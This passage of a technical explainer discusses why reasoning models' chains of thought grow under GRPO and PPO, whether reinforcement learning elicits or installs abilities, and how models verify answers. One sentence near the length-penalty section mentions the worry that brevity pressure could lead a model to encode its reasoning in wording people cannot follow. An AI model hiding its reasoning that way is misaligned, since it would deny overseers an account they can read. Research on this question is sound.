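J = E[ (1/G) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1/|o<sub>i</sub>|) Σ<sub>t</sub> min( ρ<sub>i,t</sub>A<sub>i</sub>, clip(ρ<sub>i,t</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A<sub>i</sub> ) ]

Here |o<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in attempt i. The ratio ρ<sub>i,t</sub> compares the probability of token t under the model being trained with its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in one update. A<sub>i</sub> is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the others in its group:

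A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose that two of four attempts are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so right attempts get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage and then divides by the attempt's length:

| Attempt | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
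| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Liu and colleagues point out that the formula favours short attempts when the answer is right and long ones when it is wrong. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token attempt receives only a tenth of the penalty that each token in a wrong 100-token attempt receives.

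Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the attempt's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions where nearly all attempts have the same outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH questions with each version and tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks.

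Under both versions, responses got longer as rewards rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after rewards had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO stopped this further growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter, without reducing accuracy. Dividing by length therefore seems to account for only part of the growth in this model. Dr. GRPO changed two things at once, but removing the division by length is the more obvious explanation for the shorter responses.

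Fatemi and colleagues object that the total penalty for a wrong answer doesn't depend on its length. It is 1 whether it is spread over 100 tokens at 0.01 each or 1,000 tokens at 0.001 each. They attribute the longer chains to the end token instead. A wrong attempt has a negative advantage, so training lowers the probability of every token in it, including the one that ended it. The next time the model reaches a similar point, it is more likely to keep writing. A right attempt makes it more likely to stop.

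The two accounts are compatible. Lowering the probability of the end token makes the model more likely to continue, with or without the division by length. Dividing by length makes this effect ten times stronger after a 100-token failure than after a 1,000-token failure, so training discourages early stopping more than late stopping.

### The same effect in PPO

Some teams saw chains grow when they trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm whose formula doesn't divide by length. Liu and colleagues inspected five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five did divide by length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pre-training, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length.

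Fatemi and colleagues offer another explanation for PPO, which depends on how it assigns credit to tokens. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from each point in the text. Let V(s<sub>t</sub>) be this prediction at token t and r<sub>t</sub> the reward at that token, which is zero until the end. The surprise at token t is

δ<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + V(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − V(s<sub>t</sub>)

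and the token's advantage is a weighted sum of the surprises from there on:

A<sub>t</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + λδ<sub>t+1</sub> + λ²δ<sub>t+2</sub> + …

A common choice for λ is 0.95. If the predictions hardly change along the way, the only large surprise, R, comes at the last token, when the reward arrives. A token k places before the end gets an advantage of λ<sup>k</sup>R, which is 0.6% of R when k is 100. The advantages in a long response add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R, whatever its length.

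Fatemi and colleagues then average over the T tokens of the response, which gives 20R/T. For a failure with R = −1, the average penalty per token is 0.02 in a 1,000-token response and 0.002 in a 10,000-token one. They conclude that with λ below 1, PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. With λ = 1, every token gets the full R, so the average doesn't depend on T. But errors in the value network add up over the length of the response, which can make training slow or unstable.

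To test this, they trained the small distilled model with PPO on only four olympiad problems, chosen because the model had failed them every time. Every attempt received a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. Selection of successful attempts can't explain this growth, because there were none.

That makes it the clearest evidence that length can grow for reasons unrelated to reasoning. But it comes from one small model and four problems, and a correlation between loss and length doesn't prove that one caused the other. The 1/T in the argument comes from averaging over tokens, which Liu and colleagues criticise. And a value network that had learned to predict −0.5 on these problems would have no prediction error at the end, so the effect should fade with enough training.

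If all attempts in a GRPO group fail, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the update does nothing. GRPO can therefore lengthen chains only through questions that the model sometimes gets right.

### When chains stay the same length or get shorter

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested what wrong attempts contribute to training. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown with GRPO, with a simpler method that only raised the probability of correct attempts, and with a version of that method that also lowered the probability of wrong ones.

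Response length stayed roughly constant when the model was trained only on right attempts. When training also included wrong attempts, right answers grew slightly longer, while wrong answers shortened at first and then grew much longer. Training with GRPO produced the same pattern. The growth in wrong answers doesn't seem to be just a result of only hard puzzles being left, because the model trained on right attempts also failed less and less often, and its wrong answers didn't grow.

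In this case, selection alone didn't lengthen the chains. We would expect this from the odds calculation above if longer attempts at a puzzle were no more successful than shorter ones, which is plausible for a model this small. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to sharing the penalty equally across tokens and scaling it by length. But their comparison removed the incorrect attempts and left the scaling in place, so the push against the end token could explain the result equally well.

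The extra length came with better accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but not in a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model solved 53.6% of test puzzles after training on right attempts only, 65.9% after training on both right and wrong attempts, and 71.4% after GRPO. The smaller model did best after training on right attempts only, solving 44.0%, compared with about 38% after either of the other two methods.

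More recent work suggests that the length bias may be small in GRPO and can even favor shorter responses in related algorithms. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, studied GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which clips whole responses where GRPO clips single tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, with both algorithms, changing only the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO, but their length collapsed under GSPO.

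Their explanation is that right and wrong attempts roughly balance in each GRPO update, so the formula's pressure toward short right answers mostly cancels its pressure toward long wrong ones. GSPO's clipping discards more of the wrong attempts, so the right ones dominate and the pressure toward short right answers outweighs the other.

When Liu, Yin and colleagues multiplied each response's loss by its length to cancel the bias in GSPO, chains became longer. The average rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11.8% to 14.7% for the smaller model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the larger. Dr. GRPO, which removes the same kind of division, had shortened wrong answers. The two results are compatible because the direction of the bias depends on whether right or wrong attempts dominate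 the update. The Dr. GRPO paper compared GRPO with and without the division, but Liu, Yin and colleagues did not, so their claim that the bias is minor in GRPO rests on reasoning about the balance between right and wrong attempts.

Training data also affects length. In the same work, GSPO shortened the vision model's responses when the model trained on a mix of science and chart questions, but lengthened them when the team added harder mathematics problems and kept the formula the same. This is consistent with selection, since longer attempts are more likely to succeed on problems that take more reasoning.

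Plesner and colleagues saw chains shorten under GRPO itself. They trained two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters on short Python programming tasks, using the usual division by length, and the median response length fell during training. Early attempts were often long and repetitive, with many paragraphs starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and some reached the 4,096-token limit before giving an answer. An attempt that runs out of tokens earns no reward for correctness, so training would favour shorter ones. Plesner and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't measure how often attempts ran out of tokens.

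### Useless text in successful attempts

The fourth cause is that training can make text more common even when it does nothing for the answer. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a remark like "Hmm, interesting" happens to appear in a successful attempt, training reinforces it as much as the line that solved the problem. The resulting text is called vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

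By itself, this mechanism is weaker than it sounds, because failed attempts make the phrases in them less likely. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts are right and that a useless phrase appears in half of all attempts. On average it appears in four right attempts and four wrong ones, so the effects cancel. In any single group the two counts typically differ by about two, which makes the phrase a little more or less likely at random. The phrase becomes steadily more common only if it tends to appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones.

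Early in training, the phrase "let me check" may often lead to a real check that catches a mistake, and training reinforces the phrase along with the check. Later, the model may get the answer right before it checks anything. The phrase then no longer helps, but without a length penalty, the reward doesn't discourage it. Once the model gets nearly every attempt right, GRPO's advantages are close to zero, so training barely changes the model's habits.

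There is little evidence for this. In one informal experiment, a model learned by reinforcement learning to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving applicants of one nationality. When the experimenter made it answer without a chain of thought, it mostly made the same decisions, with slightly lower accuracy, so by the end of training it mostly didn't need the chain. The experiment doesn't show that the chain had ever been useful, or that training had made it longer. The task is also simple enough to do in a single pass, unlike many problems that reasoning models face.

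### Telling the causes apart

The four causes make different predictions, so experiments can separate them:

| Cause | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Chains are already long before any reward, and about as long as the examples | Train on shorter solutions to the same problems |
| Selection | Among attempts at the same question, longer ones succeed more often | Train on right attempts only and see whether chains grow |
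| Training formula | Wrong answers grow more than right ones, even when no attempt succeeds in the case of PPO | Keep the data and rewards and change only the formula |
| Vestigial text | The text once helped, and removing it now makes no difference | Delete the same kind of phrase at several stages of training |

Only part of this evidence exists for R1-Zero. Its accuracy rose as its chains grew longer, and rose mostly on hard problems, which fits selection. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, so the formula may also have lengthened the chains. A rerun with Dr. GRPO would show roughly how much. The small-model experiments show that each of the first three causes can operate, but not how much each contributes in a model of R1's size.

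### Length as a design choice

Developers can also control length directly. The reward that Liu, Yin and colleagues used for all their runs included a penalty for very long responses:

R<sub>overlong</sub> = min{ 0, 0.3 · (L<sub>max</sub> − L<sub>buffer</sub> − |y|) / L<sub>buffer</sub> }

Here |y| is the response's length. For the text models, L<sub>max</sub> was 32,768 tokens and L<sub>buffer</sub> was 4,096, so a response could run to 28,672 tokens without penalty. The penalty then grew steadily, to 0.15 at 30,720 tokens and 0.3 at the limit. Since a correct answer earned a reward of 1, a correct answer at the maximum length still scored far higher than a short wrong one. A penalty like this discourages extremely long chains but does not reward the model for cutting a 10,000-token chain to 5,000.

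A length penalty that starts at the first token would push the model to shorten every chain, including ones where the extra work helps. Some AI safety researchers also worry that a model under pressure to be brief might pack its reasoning into wording that people can't follow.

Fatemi and colleagues propose shortening chains by choosing which problems to train on. They first train the model on hard problems to improve its reasoning, then on a small set of problems that it solves at least some of the time. Many rewards in the second phase are positive, and according to their analysis of PPO, positive rewards favour short responses. They report much shorter chains with similar or better accuracy, without using an explicit length penalty.

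Commercial reasoning models now commonly also let users choose an effort setting. On ARC Prize's puzzles, this setting changed the average length of o1's chains about threefold. The length of such a model's chains therefore depends partly on how much computation its developer and user choose to allow.

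## What the base model already had and what training adds

Selection can make a behaviour more common only if the model already shows it sometimes, as with the long solutions to parity. So some of what a finished reasoning model does must come from its base model, and the question is how much.

Training can elicit an ability the model already has, making the model use it more often or at better moments. For example, a model that tests one candidate in fifty might learn to test nearly all of them. Training can also install an ability by giving the network a computation it couldn't carry out before, as when a model that has never carried a digit correctly learns to do so.

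To test whether the base model already had an ability or training added it, researchers try to elicit the ability from the base model without the training. If the base model already had it, it should appear when they sample enough attempts or apply an intervention too small to contain the ability itself. If training added it, neither method should work. It is hard to know whether an intervention is small enough, because one fitted to thousands of worked examples may contain part of the skill, and one from a stronger model may contain part of the answer.

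### Two small models learn Countdown

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles. The training was identical, with 250 steps of PPO, four attempts per puzzle and at most 1,024 tokens per response. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

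To find out why, the team had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the responses: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. In the earlier puzzle (reach 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7), the last two might look like this:

| Behaviour | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | "First get close to 65 with three of the numbers." |
| Backward chaining | "To end on 65 by subtracting 7, I need 72." |

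Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama, and more often even than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times larger. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose along with its verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked, so a model can write fewer checks while it still searches.

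The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the behaviours caused the difference. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them before the same reinforcement learning. They call this priming. In another experiment, they continued Llama's pre-training on mathematical web text instead.

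| Llama's preparation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty chains, or placeholder tokens of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Chains with all four behaviours | Matches or exceeds Qwen |
| The same behaviours, but only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |
| 8.3 million tokens of web text rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| 8.3 million tokens of web text with few of them | Limited improvement |

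The placeholder result shows that getting Llama to write more wasn't enough. The result with wrong solutions is more surprising, because those examples couldn't teach Llama which combinations work. But they could teach it to test a candidate and try another, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the attempts where this led to a right answer. When priming had given Llama all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

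For the web text, the team had Qwen-2.5-32B sort documents by whether they showed the behaviours, then rewrite both groups as questions with thinking and answers. Because Qwen rewrote both groups, exposure to its writing can't explain the whole difference, although its instructions explicitly asked for the behaviours only in the group that already showed them. Verification and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from mathematical collections, so ordinary pre-training may give a model little practice in them.

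It isn't clear whether priming elicited the behaviours or installed them. A thousand examples is very little training, but they came from a much stronger model, so priming was also a small amount of distillation. The experiment shows that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model does at the start. It doesn't show that the behaviours are necessary, as Gandhi and colleagues claim, because it covered only two 3-billion-parameter models and one game. A longer run with more attempts per puzzle might have produced rare checks in Llama's responses and reinforced them.

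### Steering a base model at the right moments

A more direct test leaves the base model's weights unchanged and alters its activations while it generates text. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, with a method that was heavily revised for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The revised method has four steps.

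**Sorting sentences.** The team collected 430,122 sentences from reasoning models' chains and averaged the activations over each sentence to get a list of numbers x. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild x from a few features:

z = TopK( W<sub>enc</sub>(x − b<sub>enc</sub>) ),  x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². TopK keeps the three largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. Because z typically has only about 10 to 20 entries, each feature has to stand for a broad kind of sentence. A language model then gave the features names such as "Listing Given Data" and "Performing Calculation Steps". For one model with 15 features, five retrainings from different random starts matched on 93% of features on average. A person who labelled the same features independently agreed fully or partly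 with 14 of the 15 names.

The team runs the base model on a chain of thought that the reasoning model wrote, and marks a possible place to steer wherever the base model's most probable next token differs from the one in the chain. The team then categorizes each place by the strongest feature in the reasoning model's activations at that point.

**Fitting category vectors.** Each category c gets one steering vector V<sub>c</sub>, and a small network sets the vector's strength α from the base model's activations h. Steering changes h to h + α(h, c)V<sub>c</sub>. The team adjusts the vectors and the network so that the base model becomes more likely to write the reasoning model's token.

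During generation, the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the system adds the vector for the category the autoencoder selects. Elsewhere, the base model runs unmodified.

The result is a hybrid model in which the base model writes every token, but the reasoning model decides when to steer and which vector to use. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid recovers:

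recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

If the base model scores 60%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 75%, recovery is 75%.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were Open-Reasoner-Zero models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained directly from Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning. Another four were distilled from R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had received both kinds of training. According to the final abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, the hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the distilled ones. The vectors also fitted the first group much better. The distilled pairs recovered less even though the system steered more of their tokens, 12–24% compared with 5–12% in the first group.

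In one example, the problem is to find the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong without steering. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which give the right answer, 17. It checked the condition only at x = 0, ½ and 1 and never proved that 17 is the maximum.

### From the first version to the second

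The October 2025 version covered five pairs. Its best result was a 91% recovery for QwQ-32B on MATH500 (500 competition problems), with 12% of tokens steered. Venhoff and colleagues treated QwQ as a product of reinforcement learning and concluded that this training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. They suggested that distillation might do the same, since the two larger distilled pairs had recovered 57–58%.

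The revised version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* adds the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models and concludes that distillation installs new mechanisms, the opposite of its earlier conclusion. It also moves QwQ out of the reinforcement learning group. An earlier ICML abstract counted five models in that group.

Much of the method changed too. The first version used the category vectors and a general "bias vector" for the overall style of a reasoning model's chains. The revised version sets the steering strength with a trained network and gives the base model a bare question-and-answer prompt. In the first version, the four distilled pairs averaged 34% recovery on MATH500. The revised figure of 11% may not cover the same benchmarks, but the drop suggests that recovery depends on the steering procedure as well as on what training did to the model.

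The gap between 76% and 11% has other possible explanations. The chains used to fit the vectors were cut off at 2,048 tokens, and distilled models often write more than that, so their vectors may mostly reflect the openings of chains. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled pair, 82% of the steering on MATH500 went to the "Problem Restatement" category. Also, all four models trained purely by reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5, the family that already showed the useful behaviours in the Countdown experiment. A Llama base model might have much less for the same training to elicit.

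### Whether the reasoning model passes on the answer

The hybrid is limited as evidence because the reasoning model can solve most of these problems by itself and influences the text at many points. Its choices might be supplying the solution.

The 15 steering vectors could carry enough information for this, although Venhoff and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that they couldn't. A choice among 15 categories carries up to 3.9 bits, so 50 steered tokens could carry up to 195 bits, while a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. The more relevant limit is that the vectors are the same for every problem, so a push towards "Numeric Computation" makes calculation more likely but doesn't determine whether the next digit is 7.

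Another reason the objection applied more strongly to the first version is that it tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, so the reasoning model could in effect select "16" or "17". In the revised version, the trained network sets the strength from the base model's activations.

The first version also included three controls, all run with Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH500:

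| System | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector plus random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector plus category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

The bias vector alone accounts for 13.4 points of the hybrid's 21-point gain. Most of the gain in this pair therefore came from a general push towards writing like a reasoning model, and applying the right vector at the right moment added about 7 points. The controls show that the choice of category matters, but they can't rule out that the reasoning model passes on hints, because choosing categories at random would remove the hints too.

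The distilled models are a better argument against the objection. In the first version's tests, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on MATH500, almost the same as QwQ, so it had about as many answers to pass on. If the hybrids worked mainly by passing on answers, the distilled pairs should have recovered far more than 11% in the revised experiment. This isn't conclusive, since poorly fitted vectors would also transmit hints poorly. A cleaner test would use only problems that the reasoning model gets wrong. If the hybrid still beats the base model on those, the reasoning model can't have supplied the answers.

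In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B-Base write solutions while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model replaced single tokens where the two models' predictions differed most. Replacing about 8% of tokens recovered most of the larger model's advantage. With these replacements, the small base model outperformed the reasoning model of its own size.

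The helper seems to guide the choice of approach more than it supplies the final answer. The disagreements are most common about 5% of the way into a response, and planning words make up 14% of the tokens with the largest disagreements but only 1.9% of all tokens. However, the helper is 13 times larger than the small model and writes actual tokens, so it could easily be supplying knowledge that the small model lacks.

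Choosing an approach may be the hardest part of a problem, though. In both experiments, the base model carries out steps that another model helped select. This is evidence that the base model could already execute those steps, but it doesn't show that it could decide when to use them. If making that decision is also an ability, reinforcement learning may have added it.

### How small the change can be

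Another way to test for elicitation is to train the model itself but allow only a tiny change. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, did this with low-rank adapters, which add a restricted correction to a weight matrix W. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the new matrix is

W′ = W + baᵀ

where a and b are single lists of numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary training can change 16.8 million numbers independently. The adapter has 8,192.

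When the matrix receives activations h, the adapter adds (a·h)b to the output. The number a·h determines how strongly the adapter acts at this token, and b is the direction of the change. This is much like the hybrid's steering vector and trigger combined, except that no reasoning model processes the text alongside the adapted model. The adapted model's own activations determine when the adapter acts, so no other model can supply the answer during generation.

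Venhoff and colleagues cite a recovery of 73–90% for these adapters. This may not be comparable with the 76% for the hybrids, because recovery can mean a share of the final score or a share of the gain. If the original model scores 60% and full training raises it to 80%, an adapter that reaches 72% has 90% of the final score but only 60% of the gain. According to Hu and colleagues, the adapters were in all layers, and a sparse autoencoder trained on them yielded interpretable features. They also describe work by Sinii and colleagues (2025), who trained steering vectors for each layer and found that the gains from reinforcement learning were spread across the whole network.

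These results make it unlikely that a model needs extensive changes to its weights to start reasoning at length. They are weaker evidence that it learns nothing new, because one rank-1 adapter in each of 32 layers still adds up to 262,144 trained parameters, which could encode a new procedure as well as improve when the model uses old ones. The evidence of a backtracking direction in base models more specifically supports elicitation, the view that training draws out abilities the model already had.

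### Sampling the base model many times

The remaining test needs no change to the base model at all. If an ability is already there but rare, it should show up in a large enough number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

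A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 87%. Researchers don't know this chance in advance, so they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in four samples, the estimate for pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose there are two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. Averaged over the two problems, the scores are:

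| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), found this kind of crossing in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families and training algorithms, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The base models could also already produce the trained models' reasoning with reasonable probability. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Distilled models, however, could go beyond their base models because they had learned new patterns from a teacher.

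A high pass@k doesn't always mean that the model can reason its way to the answer. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a pass@1,000 of 63%. Programming problems are much harder to pass by luck. A nonzero probability is also not enough to show that a solution is "already in" the base model, because a language model gives nearly every text some probability. If a correct solution has a one-in-a-billion chance, nobody will ever see the base model write it, so it makes little sense to call it an existing ability.

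However, a survey by Hu and colleagues reports that Liu et al. (2025), a different team from the one behind Dr. GRPO, found that trained models could produce solutions absent from the base model. The survey also describes a possible way to reconcile this with the earlier finding. In controlled synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning improved performance on unfamiliar problems if the model had first learned the basic skills separately, but the model generalised poorly if it had first learned from complete worked solutions. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach a model to combine two operations it can already perform, even if the base model almost never combines them.

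The dispute hasn't ended. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can improve beyond its base model by training on a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. This could plausibly work by making successes on hard problems more frequent. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a hard problem, 16 attempts will almost never include a success to reinforce. Practice on easier problems might raise that chance to one in a hundred, and the hard problem would then start to produce useful rewards.

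Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage* that supervised training can also cause the loss at large k. They trace it to points where the training examples take one of several reasonable paths with no reason given. They trained small models to find a route through a graph whose branches look equally good at the start. Pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell, and the models became very confident in wrong branches as well as right ones. When the solutions ran backwards from the target, there was no choice to make, and pass@k stayed close to perfect. Reinforcement learning produced the same contrast between the two setups.

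They found something similar on grade-school mathematics, where half of the training solutions used ordinary language and half used code. Pass@k at large k fell sharply during training if each problem came with only one kind of solution, but barely fell if each came with both. Making a trained model vary its first few tokens recovered some of the loss, so the model could still produce at least some of the missing solutions, and training had only made it stop producing them by default. A lower pass@100 is therefore poor evidence that training has removed an ability. It also doesn't show that training has added nothing, because a model can learn something new and become less varied in the same run.

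### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning favours elicitation. The hybrids recovered most of the gap with skills that the base models could already execute, and Llama improved much more once its starting text included checks and second attempts. The best-supported description is that this training makes existing steps more frequent and better timed. The synthetic experiments suggest that it can also combine skills in new ways when the model already has each one, so Yue and colleagues' strict limit probably doesn't hold under every training setup.

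Distillation seems to add more, though the evidence is thinner. The distilled hybrids recovered little, and Yue and colleagues found that distilled models could exceed their base models. Park and colleagues (2025), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that supervised training and distillation brought many new attention heads into use for reasoning, while GRPO brought in far fewer. But the 1,000 examples that helped Llama improve on Countdown also came from another model, and even examples with wrong solutions worked. Some of what a student model learns from a teacher's chains may therefore be a habit of trying again rather than a new skill.

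R1 had both kinds of training, and the steering experiments covered models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the split between the two in R1 is unknown. Outsiders can't run these tests on the strongest closed models because they would need the weights of both the base model and the finished model.

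## Verification: checking a candidate answer

Examples containing checks helped Llama learn Countdown, but a chain can contain the wording of a check without any checking, so verification needs a definition that such text can fail. A model verifies a candidate answer if

- it computes something that depends on whether the candidate meets the criterion, and
- the text it writes afterwards depends on the result.

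A comparison with a stated target can meet both conditions. In the puzzle with target 65, a model gets 79, writes "too many" and tries something else. This is verification if the model would have accepted 65 at the same point. Its words alone aren't enough to tell, but a researcher can replace 79 with 65 and see whether the model accepts it.

A re-derivation that repeats the same error is a harder case. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 6 as 112, then repeats the calculation the same way and gets 112 again. The later text does depend on comparing the two results, because a mismatch would have changed it. But if the error always repeats, the results agree whether the answer is right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct. Dividing 112 by 6 would have exposed the mistake, because the result is not 17.

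Small models seem prone to this kind of agreement. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four ordinary models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The models relied heavily on attention heads that compare the numbers in the text. These heads are in the lower and middle layers, but the models mostly compute the sum in higher layers, too late for the comparison. The heads can catch the mismatch between 13 and 16, but should tend to miss the error if both numbers are 16. When the researchers fed activations from higher layers back into lower ones, the models detected errors much better. Writing out a fresh calculation might have a similar effect, since it makes the result available to the lower layers on the next pass.

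The third case is "Let me check: 55 + 36 − 19 + 7 = 79, so the answer is 79." This isn't verification, because the model restates the sum and does not compare the result with 65.

A correct check can still fail the definition if it doesn't affect the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered numbers in the earlier steps of a chain, left a correct check in place, and made the model answer immediately. In one of their examples the model used the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it gave a wrong answer despite the check. Steering the activations at that step could also make a model use a check that had not been affecting its answer.

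### When checking is easier than finding

Checking uses tokens, and it is most useful when it is easier than finding the answer. Factoring is the standard example. Splitting 8,051 into two smaller factors by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, because the first prime that divides it is 83, while checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the number grows, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor numbers with hundreds of digits.

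Countdown has the same property on a smaller scale. Four different numbers can form 7,680 expressions, counting every order, bracketing and choice of operation. Checking one takes three operations and a comparison.

An obscure fact is harder to check. If a model gives 1907 as the year a small town's library opened, it can test this only against the same memory that produced it. It might rule out a year before the town existed, but it can't easily tell 1907 from 1909. A second attempt at recall is about as hard as the first and may well repeat its error.

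Whether a check helps depends on how differently it treats right and wrong candidates. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, s the chance that the check accepts a right candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the model keeps making independent attempts until the check accepts one, the accepted answer is right with probability

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p = 30%, this gives:

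| Accepts right candidates | Accepts wrong candidates | Final accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 79% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 50% | 44% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 1.1 |

The check in the last row has no value, because its result doesn't depend on whether the candidate is right. The repeated derivation of 112 belongs in that row.

### A verification circuit in Countdown

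In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how a network checks an answer internally. They chose Countdown because it requires search and the prompt states the target number. A model can check a candidate by using attention heads to attend to that number, so the researchers had a good idea of where in the network to look.

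Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with R1-Zero's recipe, which made the model's output very uniform. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model wrote "(not 28)" after each of four failed attempts and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. Such uniformity is usually a drawback, but here it meant that the verdict always came at a predictable token, so the researchers could examine the activations just before it.

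They started at the output end by training a linear probe at each layer to separate successful attempts from failed ones. Its accuracy mostly stayed above 90% after the first few layers. The model was about to write "this" or "not", so the probe may have been detecting the next word as much as whether the sum was correct. They took a "valid" direction and an "invalid" direction from the probe's weights. In a few examples, adding the valid direction made the model announce success at 52 when the target was 46.

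Next they looked for the parts of the network that write these directions. The feed-forward block in each layer adds

Σ<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>

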